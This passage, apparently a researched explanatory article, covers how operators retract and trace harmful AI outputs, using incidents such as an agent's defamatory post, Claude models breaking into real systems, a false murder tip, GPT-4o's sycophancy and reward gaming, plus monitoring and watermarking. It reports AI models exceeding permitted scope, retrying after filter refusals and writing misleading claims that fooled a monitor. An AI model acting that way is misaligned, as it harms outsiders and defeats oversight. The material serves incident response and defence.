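# Retracting and tracing AI-generated content after a deployed model misbehaves

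## What retracting and tracing mean, and what stands in the way

Retracting AI-generated content means removing it or publicly declaring it wrong. Tracing means linking content, or an action, to the model behind it and if possible to the particular session. Most of this work falls on the operator, the company or person running the AI system that misbehaved. The operator is often different from the provider, which makes the model and offers it to others. For example, if a shop uses another company's model to answer complaints, the shop is the operator and the other company is the provider.

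How hard it is to retract and trace AI-generated content depends on what the system did. Harmful outputs, which can be text, images, audio or video, are hard to retract because people can copy them, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Agents are AI systems that act through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or filling in web forms. They can therefore also take harmful actions, such as deleting a database, making a wrong payment, or uploading a malicious software package to a public repository, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did during a security test. The main question about a harmful action is whether anyone can undo its effects. Many incidents raise both problems, because publishing is an action that leaves an output behind.

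In one such incident in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then searched the web for personal information and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, with made-up details presented as fact. Nobody knew at first who ran the agent, though its operator later came forward. No AI company could simply switch it off either, because agents of this kind run on free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

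### An invented example

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an agent to handle complaints and run its social media account. The agent misreads a refund request and labels the customer, Jonas Weil, a fraudster. It publicly posts the accusation, giving Weil's full name and including a generated image of him in handcuffs. It emails the same text and image to 40 other customers. Then it changes Weil's account record from "active" to "blocked for fraud".

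The effects are now in three places. The account record is in a system the retailer controls, where its staff can change the entry without asking anyone. The public post is on a system someone else runs. The retailer can delete its own post there, but reposts from other accounts and previews in search results stay up unless the platform or search engine removes them. The rest are copies that nobody can take back: the emails in 40 inboxes, the screenshots, and whatever readers remember. Screenshots can outlast deletion, as those of posts by xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025. Shambaugh worried about another kind of copy, made when an employer asks a chatbot to review a job application and the chatbot finds and repeats the agent's post.

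Whether an action counts as reversible usually depends on who controls what it changed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, counts an action as reversible only if that software can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot without outside coordination. Sending an email, posting in a public channel and deleting a file from somebody else's storage all fail this test.

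Control is not quite enough for exact restoration. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition can fail even for a record in the retailer's own database. If a delivery contractor saw the fraud flag and cancelled Weil's order, restoring the record will not get Weil the sofa. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that people should describe an undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a software release.

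It is hard to say how much of what agents do cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115, or 57%, are in the most severe of five classes in their draft catalogue. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool. The labels are also uncertain. One of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and agreed with the catalogue on only 75 of 148 tools. The reviewer rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the catalogue did, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery. Even the people who design such schemes have trouble settling in advance what an operator can undo.

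### Four remedies

An operator can try four things. It can remove content, by deleting its own post or asking the host platform to remove it (a takedown). It can mark content, which means leaving it up with a notice that it is AI-made or false. It can reverse an action, which engineers call a rollback when it returns a system to a saved earlier state. If an action cannot be reversed, the operator can compensate or correct with a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund, an apology or a second email.

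| Where the effect lies | Remove | Mark | Reverse | Compensate or correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own systems (Weil's account record) | Delete the fraud note | Flag the entry as wrong | Restore the earlier record, if a copy exists | Make good what the block cost Weil |
| Systems run by others (the post and its reposts) | Delete the post; request takedown of reposts | Ask the platform to attach a notice | Only with the host's help, and never for what people have already read | Publish a correction on the same account |
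| Copies nobody can recall (emails, screenshots, memories) | Not available | Only where a copy resurfaces on a cooperating platform | Not available | Write to the 40 customers; correct the claim publicly |

Labelling content as AI-generated does not mark it as false. An "AI-generated" label on the handcuffs picture would be accurate but would do Weil little good, because a reader can accept that the picture is synthetic and still believe the accusation. A retraction therefore needs a notice that the accusation is untrue. Much AI-made material is also true, and *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises the conflation of AI generation with disinformation. It also criticises the related practice of turning hidden technical signals into visible labels on individual works that people and AI made together.

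Compensation raises the different difficulty of who decides when it has worked. Three papers would classify the 40 emails differently. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* calls a sent email irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call it compensable, because a correction can follow. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if someone can still delete the stored message. These classifications conflict less than they seem to, because each uses a different test. The first is whether the software can undo the email unaided, the second is whether the result is acceptable under the user's revised instructions, and the third is whether information got out.

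None of those tests depends on whether Weil finds the correction acceptable. Zhai and colleagues take the standard from the user directing the agent, and Waghmare and Sufi take it from the party whose ability to recover is being assessed. That is reasonable when the only person affected is the agent's own user, but much less so when the agent has accused a stranger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* comes closer to what Weil needs by proposing that every action carry an identifier, so that an affected outsider can find the event, contest it and get a record corrected without access to the operator's internal tools.

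### Recognising the content again

A copy has to be found before it can be removed, and a picture can be traced to a model only if something links the two. Information on where content came from and how it changed is called provenance. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, describes the main techniques.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes with the slightest edit, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same when someone compresses or crops a picture. If a stranger trims the handcuffs image and reposts it, the cryptographic hash no longer matches, but the perceptual hash still may. Platforms already share databases of hashes of known harmful images. Hashing works only if somebody already has the original, and a match shows that two files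 are alike but not who made them.

A watermark here is a hidden statistical signal embedded in an output as the model generates it, which a matching detector can find later. The signal is in the pixels or words, so copies contain it too. An operator cannot add one to copies already in circulation. Most text watermarks carry no information beyond their own presence, according to NIST, so they could link a text to a model but not to the session that produced it.

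Signed metadata is descriptive information attached to a file, with a digital signature that reveals later tampering. Content credentials are signed metadata that records a file's origin and edits in the format of the industry standard C2PA. Social media platforms often strip metadata when users share files, and copied and pasted text generally carries none. A valid signature also shows only that the signer vouched for the information, so the retailer's picture could have valid credentials and still implicate an innocent man.

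Any detector makes mistakes. Its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. At a rate of 1%, a scan of a million unmarked images would produce 10,000 false alarms, each of which might lead a platform to take down somebody else's picture or an investigator to blame the wrong provider. Detectors can also miss marked items. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites recent studies in which researchers removed, forged or degraded watermarks and provenance signals by relatively simple means. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a picture did not come from a given model, and a watermark on its own does not prove that it did.

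### The order of work

The basic sequence comes from computer security. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) divide the work into detecting an incident, responding to it and recovering from it. Responding includes investigating what happened and how far it reached, and containment, which means keeping the incident from spreading. They don't say which of these should come first, and they advise weighing a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation in each case. At the furniture retailer, the agent can post again at any moment, so the staff first cut off its access to the social media account, the mail system and the database. They save the records and use them to list every post, email and changed field. Then they delete the post, request takedowns, restore Weil's account, and write to Weil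 and to the 40 customers. These steps overlap in practice, and the staff should write to Weil without waiting for the last takedown.

Guidance on responding to AI incidents is new. *AIR* (2026), which builds detection, containment and recovery into an agent's execution loop, describes itself as the first incident response framework for language model agents. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed playbooks for responding to AI incidents as something organisations could develop.

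The limited guidance available differs on what to do first. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* puts containment before investigation, because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before any reviewer sees one. It calls for at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes, without knowing the cause. Broader measures follow within a day, and a fix at the source follows over days or weeks. Staff monitor the system after each stage, since a single clean test proves little when outputs vary. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on an online forum, puts evidence first. It proposes that the team secure logs, note model versions and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs before anyone's preferred explanation becomes the official one. The two approaches are mostly compatible.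 For example, staff can stop an agent by revoking its passwords instead of wiping its workspace, which would destroy evidence.

Deletion creates a sharper conflict. The accusation gains new readers every minute it stays up, so Weil will want it removed at once. But the live post is also a record of what people saw, when they saw it and who passed it on. eSafety's *How to collect evidence*, advice from Australia's online safety regulator, acknowledges that people who suffer serious abuse usually want the material removed immediately, but tells them to save the web address, account names, dates and screenshots first, because the evidence disappears if the platform blocks the account. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese guide for people whom AI systems falsely accuse of crimes, also recommends taking screenshots before reporting the content or asking for its removal.

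The guide also describes a case that suggests why such records matter. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company, in part because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters had not shown any harm. Someone in Weil's position might likewise need to show who read the accusation and what happened as a result. This creates a conflict of interest, because the fastest possible deletion also destroys evidence against the operator.

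For a single post, the delay need only be a few minutes, long enough to save the page and the image before deleting them. Reconstructing what the agent did takes more than those copies, and the logging has to be in place beforehand. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the logs should cover at least the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls, the queries to any retrieval system, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. Such logs contain a lot of personal data, and in this example they also preserve the accusation that the retailer is trying to withdraw. Nelson and colleagues recommend limiting access to incident records to authorised staff, and Microsoft advises operators to resolve the conflict between detailed logging and privacy defaults before an incident happens.

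Possessing sexualised images of people under 18 is usually illegal, so eSafety tells people not to take screenshots of them and to report the web address and account names instead.

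## Stopping the model and finding everything it did

Cutting off an agent's access, as the furniture retailer's staff did, suits an operator with one agent and a few passwords. A company whose model millions of people use has more to consider when choosing whether to restore an earlier version, change the model's instructions, disable one function or suspend the whole service. These measures differ in speed and in how much they disrupt people who were using the system without trouble.

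### How OpenAI withdrew a model update

In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these measures within about a day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the timeline. On Thursday, April 24, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

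The full rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would follow later on Tuesday, April 29. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Noticing the problem took longer than fixing it. Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. An operator whose tests don't measure the problem has to work out from complaints and usage data that its model has changed for the worse.

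The main advantage of a rollback is that it doesn't require a diagnosis. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the flattery, so there was no single faulty part to remove. But the rollback also removed useful parts of the update, which included work on memory and fresher data. A rollback affects only future answers, so restoring the old version did not retract the advice the model had already given that weekend.

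A rollback also does not prevent the fault from returning with the next update. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback during training, before release. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had been learning to game its rewards. It resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour began and changed the training tasks to keep the model from learning it again.

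### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | About a day for ChatGPT in 2025 | Users lose whatever the newer version did better | The earlier version has faults of its own |
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Usually small, though other answers may change too | The model may not follow the new wording, or the wording may have gaps |
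| Disable one function | Minutes, if the operator controls the access | Users lose that function | The agent can do harm with its remaining tools |
| Suspend the service | Minutes | Everyone loses everything | Posts, emails and software already released stay in circulation |

Giving a model new instructions is quick, but they cover only what their writer thought of. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

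Instructions can also contain factual errors. In several of Anthropic's security tests, the prompt contained the false statement that Claude had no internet access, and Claude broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The prohibition still applies if somebody has misconfigured the machine.

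Disabling a function is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used to allow internet access by default in its hacking tests. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows that access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The furniture retailer could similarly remove the agent's ability to post while letting it continue to answer complaints, though the agent could still email the wrong thing to the wrong customer.

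Suspension makes most sense when nobody yet knows how far the problem extends. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, 2026, the day it first saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet and before it had identified any incident. It later paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Such pauses delay a company's research. Suspending a public service is harder, because customers who did nothing wrong lose access too.

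An operator can also leave an agent running and filter its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions and refuses dangerous ones. The agent may then try something else. Anthropic tested this filter on the records of three of its incidents. The filter would have refused 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and only 7% of those of an unreleased research model, possibly because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise. In a limited number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was refused again.

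A stricter filter, built for the released model Claude Fable 5, ends the session after one flagged turn and would have stopped all three attacks. But Anthropic uses neither filter in cybersecurity evaluations, because they flag so much of the legitimate work. An operator faces the same trade-off wherever permitted actions resemble harmful ones.

Stopping the model doesn't always stop what it started. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 other people's systems, and each installation happened without further action by the model. Staff therefore need to look for programs, scheduled jobs and new accounts an agent has left behind. Some agents, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, also can't be shut down centrally.

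### What to save first

Rolling back a model or changing its instructions can destroy evidence, as wiping an agent's workspace can, because a rollback replaces the model that misbehaved and new instructions overwrite the old ones. Before making any of these changes, or while making them if the harm is continuing, staff should save the prompts, outputs, tool calls, results that each tool returned, network logs, instructions in force and exact version of the model.

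The GPT-4o episode shows why the operator has to record the model version alongside each output. Between that Thursday and the following Tuesday, a ChatGPT user might have been talking to the old model, the update with its original instructions, or the update with revised ones. Both the release and the rollback were gradual, so two people could get different versions at the same moment, and the date on a screenshot can't show which version wrote an answer.

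Investigators who have the model version and the tool results can restart the model from a chosen point in a stored transcript, edit the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. Anthropic used this method, called resampling, on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. When staff added clues that Opus 4.7's attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet had no meaningful effect until the evidence was unambiguous.

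Resampling also cast doubt on a hopeful reading of one incident, in which the unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. But when staff re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, and the company concluded in September that the stop may have been luck. A log records only one path the model happened to take, so checking whether its behaviour was typical requires access to the same model. An operator that rents its model usually can't keep a copy for such tests, so it should note the version and ask the provider to preserve it.

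Network logs are useful because they record connections to outside addresses, so they can show that a model contacted real machines whatever it wrote about them. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was connecting to real servers. In July Anthropic took such statements more or less at face value, and in September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. Anthropic also acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly before the incidents came to light.

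### Searching the stored transcripts

An operator that has stopped one harmful action still has to find out whether there were others. Anthropic's 2026 reviews describe in unusual detail how to do this and how it can fail.

The company began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff first selected the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. They then searched these for cases in which Claude had reached the internet and got into someone's systems. Six runs had led to break-ins, which staff grouped into three incidents because four of the runs had hit the same organisation. They had identified all three incidents by the end of the second day.

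Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At rates like that, spot checks are likely to miss all of them. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and with a 10% sample the chance would have been slightly under half. Anthropic has said that before the incidents it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

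The July search was fast partly because AI agents did the searching and had some freedom over where to look. It missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that had also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The failure seems to have been in collecting the transcripts, not in reviewing them.

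Anthropic then searched far more widely. It gathered about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, training tasks, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. It searched them in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total.
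2. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the four known incidents again, and no other case of similar or worse severity.

The first stage is meant to make the second practical. Both must be automated, because a person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years.

Each stage can miss things. The first depends on visible traces, so it could miss a session in which the agent reached an outside system through an internal tool and left no public address in the record. The second depends on a model's judgement, which the transcript can distort. Anthropic demonstrated this with a different monitor, which looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. Given the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, that monitor flagged around 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. After staff removed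 the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning doesn't always work, though. With the unreleased research model, the same monitor worked only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and it flagged nothing from the actions alone. A careful search would therefore check each transcript twice, with and without the model's reasoning, and follow up on anything either check found.

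Finding the four known incidents again is only mildly reassuring. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four were also alike, since all came from hacking exercises built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. A better test would be to plant invented incidents of various kinds among the transcripts and count how many the scan found.

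The result also covers only cases at least as severe as the four, in records that Anthropic searched. The UK institute's nine runs fell outside that assessment, and the institute, which had run the tests, was the first to report them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month after the scan, describes four further kinds of unintended action, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic rates these as significantly less severe than the break-ins. One of these actions was the false murder tip, which Anthropic discovered on September 28, 19 days after it published the result of the scan.

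The same caution applies to other organisations' all-clears. METR (2026) reported in August that it had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still didn't find a January incident until August. It also says that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. This gives companies an incentive to search less, because they then have less to report.

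The search is easier for a small operator. The furniture retailer can start from the session that produced the accusation against Jonas Weil and list everything the agent did in it. It can then look for other sessions with the same instructions and model version, where the agent could have made the same mistake. It should also compare the agent's own logs with the records of the systems the agent acted on, such as the mail server's list of sent messages and the database's change history. If the server sent 40 emails and the agent's log lists 38, the retailer needs to find the other two.

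### When the logs run out

Operators can search only the records they have kept. Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days after Claude sent it, and the January break-in after at least six months. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could have found neither by searching them. Operators often learn of a problem late, so they should allow for that delay when they decide how long to keep transcripts.

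Keeping every log conflicts with promises about privacy. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removed those within 30 days, and it objected that the order undermined its commitments to users. The order did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI stored no logs of their use. An operator with such an agreement has to keep its own records, because the provider will have none to search after an incident.

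One compromise is to keep a smaller record of each session for longer. An operator could delete the text of conversations after a month but retain the time, the model version, the session number and a list of the tools used. This record would show that an agent had sent a form to a police website on a given night, but staff would have to ask the police what the form contained.

Downloaded models are harder to stop and trace. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The company receives no prompts or outputs from those copies, and it can't switch them off or roll them back. Any logs are held by the person running the model, who may not have kept any and may not want to be found.

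### Identifiers for agents

Even if the provider keeps perfect logs, an outsider who receives something from an agent often can't tell whom to ask about it. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their system from July 18, flagged as spam, and ABC News reports that they didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. They had no way of connecting it to Claude. The break-ins were similar. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

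Several researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggest attaching one to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to whoever deals with it. They want to help, for example, investigators who don't know whom to investigate and people who don't know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes an identifier for every action.

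Identifiers would mainly let investigators start from a piece of output and trace it back to the session that produced it. Anthropic had to look through hundreds of millions of transcripts because it didn't know which sessions had touched real systems. If the police tip had carried a session code, an officer who doubted the tip could have sent the code to Anthropic, and staff could have opened the right transcript at once and checked what else that session had done.

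Such a scheme works only if the receiving system has somewhere to put the code, and most web forms have no such field. The code also needs a digital signature, or one agent could pass itself off as another. The provider must still have the log, because without it the code identifies little more than the company. Websites could also use a permanent code to track one person's agent across the internet. A new code for each session, which only the provider can link to a customer, would reduce that privacy risk.

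Identifiers would probably help most with careless operators, because someone who runs a downloaded model to harass people can leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse agents that carry no identifier, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and the false tip looked like any other form submission.

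## Tracing copied text back to a model

When someone copies and pastes a text, any session code attached to the original is lost, so an investigator has only the words to work from. A provider can prepare for this by watermarking its models' output, or by storing the output and searching it for a match.

Suppose a stranger pastes the furniture retailer's accusation against Jonas Weil into a forum without saying where it came from. Weil wants to know whether a machine wrote it, which company's model it was, and who was running the model. A watermark can help answer the first two questions, but identifying who was running the model usually requires records.

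### How a key leaves a pattern in the words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. Often several tokens would do equally well. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed using that freedom to hide a signal. At each position the software takes three steps:

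1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number, and uses the number to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a "green" part and a "red" part. The same key and the same previous token always produce the same split.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

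A simpler version bans red tokens, but it fails where only one word fits. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", so a ban would make the name impossible to write whenever "Obama" is red. Adding a fixed amount to the scores of green tokens avoids this, because the one sensible word scores so much higher than the alternatives that boosting them doesn't change which word is chosen.

Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector repeats the split at each position and counts how many tokens in the text are green. Somebody writing without the key picks green tokens only as often as chance would predict, so the detector looks for a surplus:

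z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much that count typically varies by chance. So z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24, a score that only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z = 4 as an example threshold, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, so the detector would flag this text as marked. If someone then rewrites the text and the count drops to 108, the score falls to 1.13. About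 one unmarked text in eight would score that high by chance, so the detector would not flag the rewritten version.

Length matters because z grows with the square root of T. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the first case, a text of 50 tokens scores 2.12 and one of 800 tokens scores 8.49. The rewritten text, at 54% green, would have to be 2,500 tokens long to reach 4. A watermark can therefore remain detectable after heavy rewriting if the text is long enough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that after strong paraphrasing by people, a detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A text of 800 tokens is about 600 words, far longer than a typical social media post.

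Quotation also weakens the signal. If a journalist quotes the 200-token text in a 2,000-token article, the surplus is still 30 but the standard deviation rises to 22.4, so the whole article scores 1.34. A detector can instead test the article passage by passage, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

In the original experiments, a small open model generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens each. On average, 159.5 tokens per text were green, and the detector found 98.4% of the texts at the threshold of 4. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, for example because it was reciting something it had memorised. The detector found every text in the three quarters with the most varied word choices.

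Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Weil" happens to be green after "Jonas", a human-written article that repeats the full name 30 times contains 30 green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### How SynthID's text method picks a word

Google DeepMind published a different method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. It holds a small tournament for each word. Suppose the model has written "The delivery was" and is about to choose between "late", "delayed" and "slow":

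1. The software draws, say, eight candidates using the model's own probabilities. A likely word can appear several times, so the draw might produce "late" four times, "delayed" three times and "slow" once.
2. The key and the few preceding words assign each different word a 0 or a 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The four winners play another round with newly assigned 0s and 1s, and then the last two play a final. The model writes the word that wins.

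The winning word tends to have more 1s than an average word. A detector with the key recalculates the 0s and 1s for every word in a text and averages them. The average should be close to one half in unmarked text and somewhat higher in marked text. As with green lists, the detector needs enough words to distinguish a small surplus from chance.

A green list shifts the model's probabilities towards certain words, so, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out, the marked output is in principle distinguishable from the model's normal output. The tournament favours a word in some contexts and disfavours it in others, so averaged over contexts, each word wins about as often as the model would have chosen it. The candidates are all drawn from the model, so the tournament can't introduce a word that the model would not have used.

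The method fails when all eight candidates are the same word, because that word wins whatever the key assigns and so leaves no evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", after which the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code contain many such positions, so their watermark is weaker.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude and says it has seen no effect on the content, creativity or readability of the answers. It also cites a test in which Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

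### Which text carries a mark

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. The company first spoke of marking future models but has since added older ones. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marking applies worldwide because, the company says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. It also covers Claude models used through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

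Text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the word choices are. Anything Claude wrote before Anthropic switched on marking for a given model is unmarked. The false murder tip that Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 came before the announcement, so a detector could not have traced it.

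OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU were to get marked text over the following weeks, while text for users elsewhere stays unmarked by default. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark for selected models in any country, but it is off by default. A retailer that rents one of those models therefore has to decide before an incident whether to make its agent's posts traceable. Google marks text from the Gemini app and website with SynthID, according to Search Engine Journal.

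Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that few people can check for any of this. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI gives access to approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case. Weil would have to persuade one of these bodies to run the test for him.

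Downloaded models are a larger gap in tracing, because whoever runs one controls the software that picks the words and can leave out the watermark as easily as an agent identifier.

### How often the detector is wrong

OpenAI reports its detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo writes that detection reached about 80% for psychology texts at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400. The rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics because it allows less freedom in the choice of words.

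These results aren't comparable with the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues got at 200 tokens, which looks better despite a much stricter threshold. The 2023 experiment used a small model and a strong push towards green tokens, while a company selling a chatbot has good reason to use a weaker one. Newer models may also put more of the probability on a single next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

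Editing a passage weakens detection more than shortening it does. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, according to Rijo. That figure depends on the passage's length, its subject and which words change, so it should not be generalized to all edited text. But a steep fall is expected with any scheme that ties each word to the words before it, because changing one word spoils the evidence at that position and at the later positions that depend on it. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, about 56% of positions survive intact when the scheme looks back one word, but only about 24% do when it looks back four. Looking back further also makes false alarms from repeated phrases less likely, so a designer has to trade resistance to editing against protection from false alarms.

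A detector that finds 80% of marked texts can still mislead an investigator who searches widely. Suppose a platform tests 10,000 texts, of which 100 carry the mark. The detector finds 80 of those, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 texts. More than half of the 179 matches are therefore false alarms.

| Texts tested | Detection rate | False positive rate | True matches | False alarms | Share of matches that are correct |
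|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 100 marked | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| The same, after edits that cut detection to 17% | 17% | 1% | 17 | 99 | 15% |
| The same unedited texts, stricter threshold | about 29% | 0.01% | 29 | 1 | 97% |
| 10,000, of which 5,000 marked | 80% | 1% | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |

The third row is an estimate that assumes the detector's scores follow a bell curve. With a stricter threshold, nearly all the false alarms disappear, but so do most of the true matches. The last row suggests that narrowing the search first is a better approach. If investigators test only posts that repeat the accusation against Weil, a much larger share of them will be marked, so a match is far more likely to be correct than in a scan of the whole forum.

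OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because the tool might miss watermarks or produce false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

### What a match leaves open

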